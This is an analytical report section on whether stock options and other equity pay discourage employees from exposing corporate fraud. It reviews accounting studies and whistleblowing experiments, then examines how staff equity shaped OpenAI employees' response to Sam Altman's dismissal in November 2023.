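Holderness and colleagues looked beyond companies accused of fraud. They analysed 9,508 firm-years (one firm-year is one company observed for one year) between 2004 and 2016 to see whether rank-and-file options are associated with earnings management. Earnings management means using accounting judgements or business transactions to mislead people about a company's performance, and much of it is legal.

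Companies can manage earnings in their accounts, for instance by recording revenue early, or through real activities, by changing how they run the business. Holderness and colleagues looked for signs of two such changes, selling on excessively lenient credit and producing more goods than the company can sell. Overproduction raises reported profit because accountants spread a factory's fixed costs over everything it makes. If the fixed costs are $1 million, each unit is assigned $100 of them when the factory makes 10,000 units and $50 when it makes 20,000. A company that sells 10,000 units either way reports $500,000 more profit in the second case, although it also has 10,000 unsold units.

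*How Rank and File Equity Compensation Affects Earnings Management* (CLS Blue Sky Blog, 2019) reports more earnings management when employees had more options, and the increase came from real activities instead of changes on paper. The analysis compares each company with itself over time and adjusts for its executives' incentives. The article suggests that ordinary employees have more opportunity than executives to manage earnings this way because they work closer to production and sales. The link between options and earnings management was weaker at companies with more independent boards.

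The link between option grants and whistleblowing was stronger at companies with fewer employees. In a small company, each person's work affects the share price more, and colleagues can more easily check on each other. In a big one, a single person's work barely affects the price, so employees can leave the effort to others. For this reason, some economists doubt that options motivate ordinary staff at all. That doubt applies less to disclosure, because a clerk in a company of 50,000 can't raise the share price by working harder but can lower it by giving a regulator proof of fraud.

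Holderness and colleagues tested Sloan's two explanations on their own data, and neither accounted for the link. They found some evidence that cash constraints affected how many options companies granted in a given year, but very little evidence for overvaluation.

This answers Sloan only in part. It shows that his explanations don't account for a link between options and earnings management at companies in general, but not whether they account for the grants in Call and colleagues' sample, which came from different companies and mostly from earlier years. Holderness and colleagues also didn't measure whether employees kept quiet about misconduct. A production manager who fills a warehouse to improve the quarter's results has taken part in something misleading, but may have broken no law and so have no crime to report. If options make people more willing to do that, they might also make people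 more willing to overlook worse conduct by their superiors, but the study didn't test this.

Executives, rather than employees, may have initiated the extra earnings management. Holderness and colleagues say they can't separate what executives ordered from what staff did on their own. *Does Equity-based Compensation Cause Firms to Manage Earnings Per Share?* gives a reason why executives might have ordered it. When employees exercise their options, the company issues new shares, which spreads the same profit over more shares and lowers earnings per share. The study compares companies whose options ended up just worth exercising with companies whose options narrowly missed, so luck largely determined which group a company was in. The companies that had to issue shares managed their earnings to make up for the fall. Executives could do this even if no employee cared about the share price.

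Executives may also find misreporting easier to excuse when it enriches their staff. The conference paper *Broadly-Distributed Equity-Based Compensation and Earnings Management* draws on psychological research suggesting that people justify dubious behaviour more easily when it benefits others.

### Evidence that employee ownership reduces misconduct

Nobody seems to have published a replication of the comparison between companies with and without whistleblowers. Later researchers have instead mostly studied whether companies whose staff own shares commit less misconduct, and several have found that they do.

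*Keeping them honest?* (Birkhead, 2024) found that managers at large American companies manipulated earnings less between 2008 and 2019 where employees owned shares. Birkhead argues that such employees watch each other more closely and get more information about the business, which makes it harder for managers to hide poor results. *Do non-executive employees matter in curbing corporate financial fraud?* (Wu, Cao and Zhang, 2023) used differences in when Chinese companies adopted employee share plans to study the plans' effect on fraud. Fraud fell after adoption, and the improvement came from shares held by ordinary employees, not those held by executives. *Nonlinear Effect of Employee Ownership on Organizational Financial Misdeeds* (Kim and Patel, 2024) found fewer misdeeds at investment firms with medium to high employee ownership, but no significant reduction at low levels. Karimi reports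 that data breaches were also less common at companies where more employees took part in a share plan.

Equity may have different effects on whether employees prevent misconduct and whether they expose it. This would explain these results better than a simple claim that equity corrupts. Before a fraud begins, an employee with shares has a reason to stop it, because it could destroy the value of those shares. Once the fraud has inflated the share price, the same employee may lose money by revealing it. Employee ownership could therefore make fraud rarer but harder to expose when it does occur.

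The form of the stake may also matter. Birkhead notes that employees in share ownership plans often can't sell until they retire or leave, so they gain little from a price that is inflated for a year or two, whereas option holders can sell while the price is high. Armstrong, Kepler and colleagues (2022), in *Rank-and-File Accounting Employee Incentives and Financial Reporting Quality*, found that companies that paid their accounting staff well tended to publish better reports, but reports were worse where that pay was contingent instead of fixed. Both patterns were stronger when senior executives had more reason to misreport.

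Managers can use employees' shares to win allies even when nobody has committed fraud. Karimi summarises a model by Pagano and Volpin (2005) in which a manager who fears a hostile takeover offers workers high wages or shares so that they will side with management. Consistent with this model, Masulis and colleagues (2020) found that employees' voting rights allowed managers to pursue acquisitions that destroyed value. This is co-optation as defined earlier, but these managers want support in an open contest, which is easier to ask of employees than silence about a crime.

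Newer work suggests other reasons why employees speak up. Harvard Business Review's *Big CEO-Employee Pay Gaps Encourage Whistleblowing* (2025) links whistleblowing to the pay gap between chief executives and staff. If companies that grant few options to ordinary employees also have wide pay gaps, their whistleblowers may have acted out of resentment, as Friebel and Guriev thought people at Enron had. *Curbing Corporate Fraud From Within* (2026) finds less fraud at companies with better-educated employees, which is mildly encouraging for AI companies.

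### Studies of executives

In the research Birkhead cites, the average employee held about $27,000 of company equity and the average manager held about $2.2 million. By size of holding, executives are therefore the closest comparison for AI staff with multimillion-dollar stakes. If stakes that large strongly encourage dishonesty, the effect should appear in the many studies of executives' equity and misreporting.

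Armstrong, Taylor and colleagues (2013), in *The Relation between Equity Incentives and Misreporting*, call the results of those studies mixed. Burns and Kedia (2006) and Bergstresser and Philippon (2006), among others, found that executives with more equity misreport or manage earnings more. Yang and colleagues (2008), whom Birkhead cites, concluded instead that managers who own shares manage earnings less.

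Risk may explain part of the disagreement. Misreporting can raise the share price but also adds the danger of a collapse, which may deter an executive whose wealth is in shares. Options can make this risk more attractive. An option to buy a share at $50 pays nothing if the share is certain to end at $50. If the share is equally likely to end at $30 or $70, its average price is still $50, but the option pays $10 on average, because its holder gains from the rise and loses nothing further from the fall. Armstrong, Taylor and colleagues found a strong link between misreporting and how much an executive gains from such volatility. Once they took this into account, how much the executive gained from a higher share price mattered little.

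Another reason could be that boards respond to misconduct by weakening the incentive behind it, so a study that compares incentives and misconduct at a single moment could miss a real link. Lee's *The Impact of Earnings Management on CEO Equity Incentives* found that companies that had managed earnings through real activities for several years gave their chief executives new equity that rewarded risk less.

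For AI companies, the type of equity therefore matters as well as the amount. Restricted stock falls in value along with the share price, so a nervous holder might prefer that a problem be disclosed early. Evidence based on options may therefore overstate how much restricted stock encourages silence. But the executives in these studies could avoid the risk by reporting honestly, while an employee who discovers someone else's fraud faces that risk whatever they do.

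### When one employee holds millions

The amounts at stake for most employees in Call and colleagues' sample were probably small. At a hypothetical company worth $2 billion with 5,000 employees, the difference between total holdings of 3.47% and 6.14% is options on $53.4 million of stock, or $10,680 per employee if spread evenly. If the options were granted at the market price, a 30% rise in the share price would gain each employee about $3,200. The difference in a year's grants is smaller, at $4,280 of stock per employee.

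A few thousand dollars seems unlikely to have determined whether people exposed a fraud, since whistleblowers often lose their careers. The options may have gone disproportionately to managers who knew about the misreporting, so that the sums that mattered were much larger than the average. Employees may have been almost indifferent between reporting and staying silent, so that a small amount was enough to change their decision. Or much of the difference may have come from something else about the companies, such as their size. The averages are consistent with all three explanations, and each would lead to a different prediction about an engineer with $10 million in shares.

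If the financial motive is real, it should be much stronger for that engineer. Someone who earns $300,000 a year and would be out of work for two years after speaking out risks $600,000 in salary. That is far more than the options are worth to an employee at the imaginary company, but the engineer's shares are worth more than 16 times the lost salary, so the threat to their value would be a much larger financial deterrent than the loss of income. Holderness and colleagues' stronger result at companies with fewer employees also suggests that the motive would be stronger at AI companies, which have small workforces for their value.

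That argument depends on disclosure lowering the value of the shares. Misreporting is a special case because the lie is about how much the company is worth, so the price falls when investors learn the truth. An AI company's staff could know about a neglected safety test or a secret arrangement with officials that investors would not mind, or would even welcome. In that case H and D would be close together for anyone who kept their shares after speaking, and a holding of $10 million would be a weaker reason for silence than its size suggests. Unvested shares would still deter disclosure, because staff who were dismissed would lose them.

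## Experiments that vary a would-be whistleblower's pay

Companies that grant many options differ from other companies in size, age and culture, so Call and colleagues couldn't show that the options themselves kept employees quiet. Experimenters can avoid this problem by assigning pay, such as restricted stock, at random. A difference in reporting then can't come from the industry people work in or from the kind of person who takes a job that pays in stock.

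Another weakness of most of these experiments is that participants only read about an invented fraud and rate how likely they would be to report it, with no real shares, boss or colleagues to lose. Bartuli, Djawadi and Fahr (2016), in *Business Ethics in Organizations*, warn that reviews of the research consistently find large differences between what people say they would do and what whistleblowers actually do. Some researchers, including these three, have therefore run experiments in which reporting costs participants real money. But they can only afford to put a few euros at risk, so these experiments can't test how people act when they could really lose a lot.

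### Students who lost money by reporting

Bartuli and colleagues put 222 students into 111 teams, each with a manager and an employee. In each of 16 rounds, a team earned 10 Taler (an experimental currency worth an eighth of a euro) by counting how often the digit 7 appeared in grids of numbers. The manager received 6 Taler and the employee 4. From the sixth round on, the manager also received 10 Taler a round to pass on to a real charity for South African children who had lost their parents to HIV. The manager could keep this money instead, and the employee then got 4 Taler of it. The theft stayed secret unless the employee reported it.

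An employee who reported lost that round's 4 Taler of charity money and then worked alone, earning 3 Taler a round instead of 8. If the manager embezzled from the sixth round, an employee who never reported it would earn 108 Taler over the whole game, and one who reported it immediately would earn 54. Of the 111 managers, 88 embezzled, and 33 of their employees reported them. The employees who reported tended to score higher on a personality scale of honesty and humility.

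Only ten of the 33 reported at the first opportunity. The other 23 first accepted at least one share of the charity's money, and they could keep what they had taken in earlier rounds. Waiting also reduced the cost of reporting, from 54 Taler in the sixth round to 29 in the eleventh and 4 in the last. A lab employee who delays disclosure until the next vesting date is in a similar position. But the falling cost can't fully explain who reported, because employees in the experiment were somewhat less likely to report managers who began embezzling after the tenth round (p = 0.069), when reporting cost less. Those employees also had fewer rounds left to change their minds.

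Every employee in this experiment profited from the theft, so we can't tell how many would have reported it if they had gained nothing. Schmolke and Utikal (2016), in *Whistleblowing*, compared people who gained with people who didn't. Participants were in groups of five and started with 100 points each. One participant could raise his or her own payment to 120, which also gave a second participant 20 extra points, took 40 from a third and left the other two unaffected. One of those two didn't know what had happened, but could deduct points from the wrongdoer if someone reported it. Reporting cost 6 points, or 30 euro cents. The table gives the share of people willing to report under each incentive.

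| Incentive to report | People who profited | People unaffected | People harmed |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 12% | 18% | 71% |
| Reward of 10 points | 44% | 88% | 100% |
| Reward of 50 points | 78% | 94% | 94% |
| Fine of 10 points for silence | 87% | 93% | 93% |
| Fine of 50 points for silence | 94% | 89% | 100% |
| An instruction to report | 47% | 41% | 76% |

Without an incentive, people who had profited reported about as rarely as people who were unaffected (12% versus 18%, not a significant difference). Being harmed had a far larger effect on reporting, even though reporting never gave victims their points back. This suggests that a small gain doesn't silence people who would otherwise have reported, because most people who weren't harmed stayed silent anyway.

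When the reward was 10 points, worth only 4 after the cost of reporting, 88% of the unaffected participants were willing to report, compared with 44% of those who had profited. The people who had profited kept their 20 extra points whether they reported or not, so their stake cost of speaking (C) was zero, and they should have found the reward as attractive as anyone else. Schmolke and Utikal had expected people to be reluctant to turn in someone who had done them a favour, and this could be why so many declined. If so, an employee who had sold every share might still feel indebted to the founders who made them rich. However, each figure in the table comes from only 15 to 18 people, and with a reward of 50 points the gap between the two groups was no longer significant.

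### Penalties, rewards and close colleagues

Fines were more effective than rewards in Schmolke and Utikal's experiment, especially for people who had profited. One explanation is that people dislike a loss more than they like a gain of the same size.

Boo, Ng and Shankar (2016), in *Effects of Incentive Scheme and Working Relationship on Whistle-Blowing*, found a similar pattern when the incentives affected people's careers. They asked 90 audit seniors and managers about reporting a partner in their firm whose wrongdoing had made a client's financial reports less reliable. Some were offered a career reward for reporting, some faced a career penalty for staying silent, and some had neither incentive. The penalty made auditors more willing to report whether or not they worked closely with the partner, but the reward was less effective when they did. According to Supriyadi and Prasetyaningsih,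 a close relationship reduced reporting only under the reward scheme. Boo and colleagues attribute this to the stigma of informing on someone close for personal gain.

Both results suggest that a dollar of equity does not have the same effect as a dollar of reward. An employee who already thinks of their shares as their own would feel a fall in the price as a loss. A million dollars of equity might therefore discourage disclosure more than a million-dollar award encourages it, particularly if the employee would be informing on close colleagues. Fear of retaliation may also weaken the effect of rewards. In the experiment in *Whistleblowing on Fraud for Pay*, money increased people's trust in the organisation and so made them more willing to report, but only when the threat of retaliation was low.

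### Why a shareholder may want a fraud stopped

Owning shares can also give staff a reason to speak up if the shares would keep more of their value after an early disclosure than after a collapse, as in the earlier example of vested shares. This is more likely to apply to people who have to hold their shares for years.

Suppose an employee holds shares worth $10 million at a price inflated by fraud. If the employee reports the fraud now, the shares will be worth $5 million. If it grows and comes out later anyway, they will be worth $1 million. Someone who can sell next week might put the chance of exposure before then at 2%. Silence is then worth 0.98 × 10 + 0.02 × 1, or $9.82 million, and C is $4.82 million. Someone who can't sell for four years might put the chance at 75%, so silence is worth 0.25 × 10 + 0.75 × 1, or $3.25 million, and C is −$1.75 million. The second employee would be better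 off reporting the fraud, even though both hold the same number of shares.

If the shares are unvested and the company fires the second employee for reporting, C becomes $3.25 million. A long-term holder therefore has a much stronger reason to use an anonymous hotline than to speak to a newspaper under their own name. The argument also depends on the assumption that the wrongdoing would eventually hurt the share price.

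An experiment in *Profit Sharing and Peer Reporting* (Carpenter, Robbett and Akbar, 2016) supports the basic idea. It put 264 students into firms of one manager and three workers. Each unit of effort cost a worker 5 experimental dollars and brought the firm 25. Some workers earned a fixed wage, while others also received a share of what the firm produced. In some firms, workers could report a colleague for shirking, and the manager could then fine that person.

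If a colleague puts in two units of effort when everyone expects six, the firm loses 100 experimental dollars. A worker with, say, a 10% share loses 10 of them, while a worker on a fixed wage loses nothing. In Carpenter and colleagues' model, the motive to report a shirker is proportional to this loss, so a worker with no share has no such motive. The students behaved much as the model predicts. Those who shared in profits were more willing to report shirkers and to do so accurately, and effort was highest in firms that had both profit sharing and reporting.

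Pay can encourage reporting even when it isn't tied to profits. Stikeleather (2013), in *The Economic and Behavioral Effects of Offering Financial Rewards for Internal Whistle-Blowing*, studied how employers can get workers to report theft by colleagues. Schmolke and Utikal describe a later version of this research, in which better-paid workers reported more often and felt more obliged to.

In both of these experiments, the wrongdoing took money from the company. In Bartuli and colleagues' experiment, it made the company money, and 55 of the 88 employees who could have reported it never did. The comparison is rough because the games differ in many other ways, but it fits the idea that a share in the company's success makes people defend the company, which can mean reporting a colleague who steals from it or keeping quiet about a manager whose theft benefits it. Carpenter and colleagues' workers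 also had an easier task than most whistleblowers, since they were telling a manager something the manager wanted to know about a fellow worker.

### Restricted stock

Restricted stock provides a more direct test, since its holders can't sell until the restriction ends. *The Effects of Compensation Structures and Monetary Rewards on Managers' Decisions* (Rose, Brink and Norman, 2018) compared managers paid in restricted stock with managers paid in stock they could sell freely, and varied the reward for whistleblowing. When the reward was large, managers with restricted stock were more likely to report than those with unrestricted stock. Without a large reward, restricted stock could make whistleblowing systems less effective.

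In Rose and colleagues' experiment, managers who couldn't sell their stock seem to have seen disclosure mainly as a threat to their shares, and needed a reward before they would risk it. The result doesn't support the idea that restricted stock encourages reporting even without a reward, as it should if long-term holders simply wanted to protect their company.

The reason unrestricted stock did worse when the reward was large is less obvious. Rose and colleagues suggest that people who can sell freely may prefer to sell before the price falls instead of reporting the fraud. A manager with restricted stock can't do that, and so must choose between reporting for a reward and waiting to see whether the fraud comes out anyway. Scheetz, Wall and Wilson, in *How stock options influence whistleblowing intentions*, a draft they were still substantially revising, cite this experiment as showing that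 unrestricted stock reduces whistleblowing compared with restricted stock. But the result depends on the size of the reward, which their summary leaves out.

The same group also studied how long holders of restricted stock have to wait for it to vest. *Restricted Stock is on the Rise* (2022) found that a longer vesting period was associated with more reporting among people in public companies and less among people in private ones.

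The public-company result is what one would expect if long-term holders want fraud stopped early. The private-company result is the opposite, which the paper explains with agency theory, the study of conflicts of interest between managers and owners. Another possible reason is that private companies can keep fraud secret for longer. Public companies publish audited accounts, and analysts and short-sellers look for errors in them, so someone with four years until vesting may expect a fraud to come out before then. If staff at a private company think exposure is unlikely, a long vesting period mostly increases what they would lose by being dismissed. The abstract doesn't report a test of this explanation. But if the private-company result holds up, it is a reason not to assume that long vesting periods would make employees of a private AI company more willing to speak.

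### Options that vest tomorrow or in four years

Scheetz and colleagues' options experiment had 211 participants, all of whom had received stock options from a current or recent employer. Most were managers or financial controllers, and about a third were executives. They read about a department manager who discovers that a superior is recording expenses as assets, which makes the company look more profitable than it is. Options made up about 80% of the manager's yearly pay, a much larger share than most employees receive.

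Half the scenarios had a quarter of the options vesting the next day, and the other half had the first quarter vesting in four years. The share price was always $30. Some participants read that the options allowed the manager to buy at $20, which put them "in the money", meaning that using them would bring an immediate profit. For the others the purchase price was $40, so the options were out of the money. Participants then rated how likely they would be to report the superior through an anonymous hotline, from 1 (extremely unlikely) to 7 (extremely likely). The average ratings were:

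| First options vest | In the money | Out of the money |
|---|---|---|
| The next day | 6.04 | 5.45 |
| In four years | 5.49 | 5.80 |

People were most willing to report when valuable options were about to vest. When vesting was four years away, they were more willing if the options were out of the money. Scheetz and colleagues explain this with construal level theory, which holds that people think concretely about near things and abstractly about distant ones. On their account, people with valuable options about to vest see clearly what they could lose and act quickly to protect it, while people with distant, out-of-the-money options think more about principles. In the other two conditions, they suggest, people's thinking is less clear, so they hesitate.

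The equity people could lose by reporting can explain three of the four averages. People with valuable options that vest in four years have something to lose, and they were less willing to report. Options that vest in four years but are out of the money are worth less, and people with those were more willing. Valuable options that vest tomorrow might also not deter people, because they can cash in the first quarter of them and then report. But options that vest tomorrow and are out of the money should deter people very little, yet people with those were the least willing to report, on average.

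The highest average doesn't fit the long-term-holder argument very well either. Those participants would soon be able to sell some of their options, so they had less reason to care about the company's distant future than people with four years to wait. Scheetz and colleagues suggest that these participants wanted to halt the damage before it got worse. This is possible, since three-quarters of their options had yet to vest, but the same motive should have been stronger in people whose valuable options were all at least four years away.

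The evidence for this pattern is weak, so it may be unwise to explain it in much detail. Scheetz and colleagues use one-tailed p-values, which are half the size of the usual two-tailed ones because they count only differences in the predicted direction. The one-tailed p-value for the interaction between vesting and price is 0.034, or about 0.07 two-tailed. It falls to 0.012 (0.024 two-tailed) when they adjust for work experience, self-interest and the wish to look good. The average of 5.80 isn't significantly higher than either of the lower two. Together, the vesting date and the option price explain less than 2% of the variation in people's answers.

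Scheetz and colleagues also recruited a comparison group of 216 salaried employees, who had no options in the experiment. They averaged 5.85, against 5.69 for the option holders, a difference that isn't significant. The researchers take this as support for Sloan, who doubted that options by themselves reduce whistleblowing. This comparison is less clean than the rest of the experiment because people weren't randomly assigned to the two groups. The comparison group was younger and had more men, and 57% of them had held options at some point, although the draft's conclusion describes them as having no experience of stock pay.

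Even the least willing group's average was well above the midpoint of the seven-point scale, while in Bartuli and colleagues' experiment fewer than four in ten people reported when it cost them a few euros. Some of that gap must come from the anonymous hotline and the different kinds of participant. But it is also easier to say on a questionnaire that you would report than to do it, and if nearly everyone says they would, a deterrent effect of pay would be hard to detect.

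### Selling before speaking

Scheetz and colleagues asked the 93 participants whose options were about to vest whether they would sell their stock after discovering the accounting problem. They report in one passage that half said yes, and in another that 65% did. Selling on such knowledge is insider trading, and when asked, 85% said they knew this. People who scored higher on self-interest were more likely to say they would sell, and people with more work experience were less likely to.

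These answers may be more believable than those about reporting, because people have little reason to claim falsely that they would break the law. But participants were just as willing to sell when their options were out of the money, even though using an option to buy a share at $40 loses money when the share trades at $30. They may have been thinking of other shares, or may not have paid much attention to their options' terms.

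Equity an employee has already sold does little to deter disclosure, so a purely selfish employee might sell first and report afterwards. Scheetz and colleagues raise this as an alternative explanation for the high willingness to report among people with valuable options about to vest. Their data don't support it, because people who planned to sell were no more or less likely to say they would report. Those who would do both were evenly split on which they would do first.

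Selling stock may even give an employee a new reason to keep quiet. If someone reports a fraud the week after selling, investigators may ask what they knew when they sold. Watkins had to explain her Enron sales in court. If employees fear this enough, being able to sell replaces the financial deterrent with a legal one. This might help explain why managers with unrestricted stock responded less to a large reward in Rose and colleagues' experiment. None of these experiments tests that explanation, since participants in an imaginary case face no investigation.

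Scheetz and colleagues note that American insider-trading law also covers shares in private companies. But staff at these companies who want to sell their shares before speaking out usually have to wait for a tender offer, and until then they have a reason to hope that nobody else speaks out.

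## OpenAI in November 2023: employees, a pending share sale and the dismissed chief executive

In November 2023, OpenAI's board dismissed the chief executive, Sam Altman, while staff were waiting for a tender offer that would let them sell shares. Nearly all of them threatened to leave unless he came back, and he returned within five days. They wanted to overrule directors whose job was to hold Altman to account, and many employees could lose a lot of money if the dismissal stood. Unlike some people at Enron, they weren't covering up wrongdoing.

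OpenAI was then a nonprofit that controlled a for-profit company. The nonprofit's board had six members: chief executive Sam Altman, president Greg Brockman, chief scientist Ilya Sutskever, and three independent directors, Adam D'Angelo, Tasha McCauley and Helen Toner. In an interview transcribed in Transformer's *Sam Altman was 'outright lying to the board', says former board member*, Toner later said the board existed to put the company's public mission ahead of profits and investors' interests.

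### From the dismissal to the return

On Friday 17 November, the other four directors dismissed Altman and removed Brockman from the board. They said little publicly except that Altman had not been "consistently candid in his communications" with them. Brockman resigned within hours, and three senior researchers followed. Mira Murati, the chief technology officer, became interim chief executive.

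Investors spent the weekend trying to get Altman back. On Sunday he and Brockman went to OpenAI's offices to negotiate, but the board instead appointed Emmett Shear, a former chief executive of the streaming company Twitch. Microsoft, which had invested billions of dollars in OpenAI, then announced that it would hire Altman and Brockman to run a new research team.

Staff signed their letter to the directors on Monday 20 November. In a passage quoted by Data Center Dynamics, they wrote that the board "did not have the competence to oversee OpenAI" and that Microsoft had assured them of jobs for everyone. Jones (2023), in *Sharks are circling OpenAI on the hunt for AI talent*, counted more than 700 signatures that day. By the end of the day, 747 of the 770 employees (97%) had signed, according to The Irish Times' *OpenAI board stands firm in face of staff revolt* (2023), though some reports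 give 745. Sutskever, who had voted for the dismissal three days earlier, also signed.

The directors held out through Monday, but late on Tuesday the two sides agreed on Altman's return. Toner, McCauley and Sutskever left the board, but staff didn't get everything they had asked for. D'Angelo kept his seat, Altman and Brockman did not regain theirs, and Altman accepted an investigation into his conduct.

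### What staff stood to lose

Instead of ordinary shares, OpenAI's staff held profit participation units, which entitle the holder to part of the company's future profits. Clark reported in *Thrive Capital to Lead Purchase of OpenAI Employee Shares* that the investment firm Thrive Capital would lead the tender offer for employees' holdings at a valuation of at least $80 billion. In October, Fortune (2023) put the figure at $86 billion. Investors had valued OpenAI at about $28 billion in April, according to a CNBC report carried by Newsio (2023).

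The sale was in its final stages when the board dismissed Altman, and could have closed the following month. Clark, Holmes and Victor report in *OpenAI’s $86 Billion Share Sale in Jeopardy Following Altman Firing* that by Saturday, three former employees who had planned to sell no longer expected the sale to happen, or expected a lower price. Suppose an employee held units worth $3 million at the $86 billion valuation. If the units moved in line with the company's value, a return to April's valuation would have left them worth about $980,000. If most of the staff had left, the units might have been worth much less.

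Altman's return saved the sale. At the end of November, CNBC's sources said that it would go ahead at a valuation of about $86 billion and that the deadline had moved to 5 January 2024. The sellers would mostly be employees. Sumability's *OpenAI Valued at $80 Billion After Microsoft-Backed Tender Offer*, a second-hand summary of a New York Times report, puts the valuation at $80 billion when OpenAI was completing the deal. The price may have fallen, or the Times may just have used a rounder figure, as Clark had.

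OpenAI had granted the units as pay, and the talks about selling them began weeks before the dismissal. If the units turned staff against the board, the co-optation was unintentional. The case also differs from Friebel and Guriev's model, in which a chief executive buys silence to protect the price of his or her own shares. Altman testified in 2026 that he had no direct equity in OpenAI, only an indirect stake through the start-up investor Y Combinator, according to Bloomberg Government's *Altman Testifies About ‘Hair-Raising’ OpenAI Chat With Musk*. His employees therefore had more money directly at stake in the share sale than he did, and they helped defend his position while protecting that money.

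### Why almost everyone signed

Toner has given the fullest account of the staff's motives from the board's side. She says people inside the company heard that either Altman would return immediately with a board of his choosing or OpenAI would be destroyed. She considers this false but says it led many people to support his return. By her account, some were about to make a lot of money from the tender offer, while others loved their team, cared about the work or didn't want to lose their jobs. Platformer's *What aren’t the OpenAI whistleblowers saying?* puts more weight on money, arguing that most employees preferred to work at a conventional start-up, partly because its commercial prospects made their equity worth millions.

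Money better explains why employees would want Altman back than why almost all of them signed the letter. Only 23 people didn't sign, so if more than 23 employees were recent recruits with nothing to sell, some of them must have signed. One more signature also had little effect on anyone's wealth once hundreds of colleagues had signed. If Altman's return was worth $2 million to an employee, and one more name made it 0.1 percentage points more likely, signing was worth $2,000 on average. The first signatures probably mattered far more, so a financial motive is more plausible for the people who organised the letter than for the last few hundred who signed.

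Peer pressure could account for many of the later signatures. As the list grew, it became easier to see who hadn't signed, and Altman's return became more likely. Toner says employees were afraid of him because they had seen him retaliate against critics, and that those who had had terrible experiences with him found it very hard to object when colleagues began calling for his return. Seeing 700 colleagues sign gave these employees a reason to sign too.

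Toner isn't a neutral witness, because the staff had demanded that she resign. Bret Taylor, who became chair of the new board, replied for the company that over 95% of employees had asked for Altman's reinstatement. That doesn't refute her, because the figure would also count anyone who signed out of fear.

Many employees may simply have believed that the dismissal was bad for the company and for the world. In their letter, they said the directors had "undermined our mission and company". Sutskever described a related argument in sworn testimony (*Ilya Sutskever deposition transcript*). He recalled executives telling the board at a meeting that OpenAI would be destroyed if Altman didn't return, which would be inconsistent with its mission. By his account, Toner replied that destroying the company would be consistent with the mission.

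Her answer makes sense for a director of a nonprofit, whose first duty is to the mission. An employee's units, however, would be worthless without the company. For employees who believed that OpenAI's success would benefit humanity, that belief and their financial interest were both reasons to sign. They may not have been able to say which had moved them, since Moore and colleagues found that people can badly underestimate such influences.

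The board also gave staff very little reason to take its side. Satya Nadella, Microsoft's chief executive, testified that he couldn't get clear answers from the directors either, and called the episode "amateur city", according to Courthouse News. That December, Toner told the Wall Street Journal only that the aim had been to make OpenAI better able to achieve its mission, and declined to discuss details, as Fortune (2023) reported. She made specific accusations the following May, saying that Altman had misled the board about the company's safety processes, hadn't told it that he owned OpenAI's start-up fund, and had lied to other directors to push her out.

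She said the board kept its plans secret before the dismissal because Altman would have done everything he could to undermine it if he had suspected anything. That doesn't explain why the directors said so little afterwards, when he already knew. Sutskever thought the process had been rushed because the board was inexperienced. Whatever the reason, employees that weekend had to weigh a known threat to the company against an accusation with almost no detail, so even someone with no units could reasonably have sided with Altman.

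### Microsoft's offer

If the employees had carried out their threat to leave, they would have wrecked the tender offer and forfeited their unvested units. OpenAI's exit agreements also put vested units at risk for departing employees who refused to promise silence, though this became public only in 2024. People trying to protect their equity would therefore make such a threat only if they expected it to work, or if another company would make up what they lost.

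Nadella testified that within 24 hours of the dismissal, Microsoft had completed the legal work for a subsidiary that could employ Altman, Brockman and potentially many of their colleagues, according to The American Bazaar. Microsoft estimated that bringing over Altman and his team could cost nearly $25 billion, or about $32 million each if spread evenly over 770 people. The money wouldn't have been spread evenly, and the estimate may include costs other than pay, but it is far too large to be ordinary salaries. The American Bazaar explains the figure by noting that pay in AI depends heavily on stock.

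The job offer is therefore hard to treat as an alternative to the financial explanation, because a generous enough offer would have replaced much of what staff gave up. The staff letter's sentence about Microsoft mentions only positions, so it isn't clear what pay most signatories expected. They had little reason to fear unemployment in any case. Jones describes Marc Benioff, head of the software company Salesforce, trying to recruit them the same day.

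Toner testified that the offer "changed the calculus" because it made the threat of a mass departure much more credible and gave Altman more leverage, California Insider reported. The nonprofit board could dismiss the chief executive, but it couldn't make staff stay. If nearly all of them left for Microsoft, the directors would control a company with few employees, while Altman continued his work elsewhere. Equity was one reason for staff to want him back, but they could force the board to take him back only because they had somewhere else to work.

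### The executives who had seen the evidence

Most of the people who signed knew little or nothing about the board's complaints against Altman. Their signatures don't show how willing they would have been to disclose wrongdoing, because they knew of none. It is unclear whether any of them would have refused to sign if they had known what the directors knew.

A few senior people had evidence and took it to the board. At the independent directors' request, Sutskever wrote a 52-page memo alleging that Altman showed a "consistent pattern of lying" and set executives against one another. He sent it as a disappearing email because he was afraid it would leak, and he kept it from Altman because he thought Altman would find a way to make the discussions disappear. Most or all of the screenshots in the memo came from Murati, and Sutskever admitted that he hadn't checked her accounts with the other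 people involved. Reporting alleged misconduct to a board against the chief executive's wishes counts as disclosure in this report, even if nobody has shown that Altman broke a law.

Sutskever probably also had one of the largest stakes of anyone at OpenAI. He testified in May 2026, in OpenAI co-founder Elon Musk's lawsuit, that his stake had been worth about $5 billion the previous November and was now worth about $7 billion, according to CNA's *Ex-OpenAI exec Sutskever says he spent a year gathering proof*. Its value in 2023 isn't public, because his lawyer told him not to give a figure at his deposition. The stake must have been worth a great deal even at OpenAI's lower valuation that year, and it didn't keep him silent.

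Sutskever's expectations help to explain this. He testified that he hadn't expected employees to feel strongly either way about the dismissal. If so, he expected OpenAI to carry on much as before under someone else, and his stake to keep most of its value. In the formula for the stake cost of speaking, D would then be close to H and C would be small, however many units he had. He had considered Altman's removal for at least a year, but by his account it wasn't feasible while most of the board was friendly with Altman, so he waited for a board that would act on what he said.

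By Monday Sutskever could see that the company might not survive, and he changed sides. He testified that he signed the letter to try to keep OpenAI from being destroyed, Fortune (2026) reported. Musk's lawyer had asked him at his deposition whether, on the Saturday after the dismissal, he was worried about losing his equity, and he answered that he was not concerned. This is the only sworn answer here to a direct question about equity that weekend, and it deserves some weight. But the question was about Saturday, two days before the letter, and few people would readily testify that they had changed their minds for money. He had another reason to be unhappy, because the board discussed a merger that weekend in which the leaders of Anthropic, a rival AI company, would take over OpenAI, and he very much opposed it.

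Murati's position is less clear. She testified that Altman had created chaos and at times deceived her, but that she had wanted him to stay as chief executive and had pressed the board for a fuller justification. She feared the company "completely blowing up", according to Khaleej Times' *In OpenAI trial, former technology chief says Altman sowed 'chaos'* (2026). Sutskever, however, testified that he and Murati had long discussed removing Altman. Toner says that two executives, whom she didn't name in the interview, told the board that Altman was the wrong person to lead the company and couldn't change, and that they have since tried to play down what they said. Money could explain such a retreat, but so could fear of Altman or alarm at how the board had handled the dismissal.

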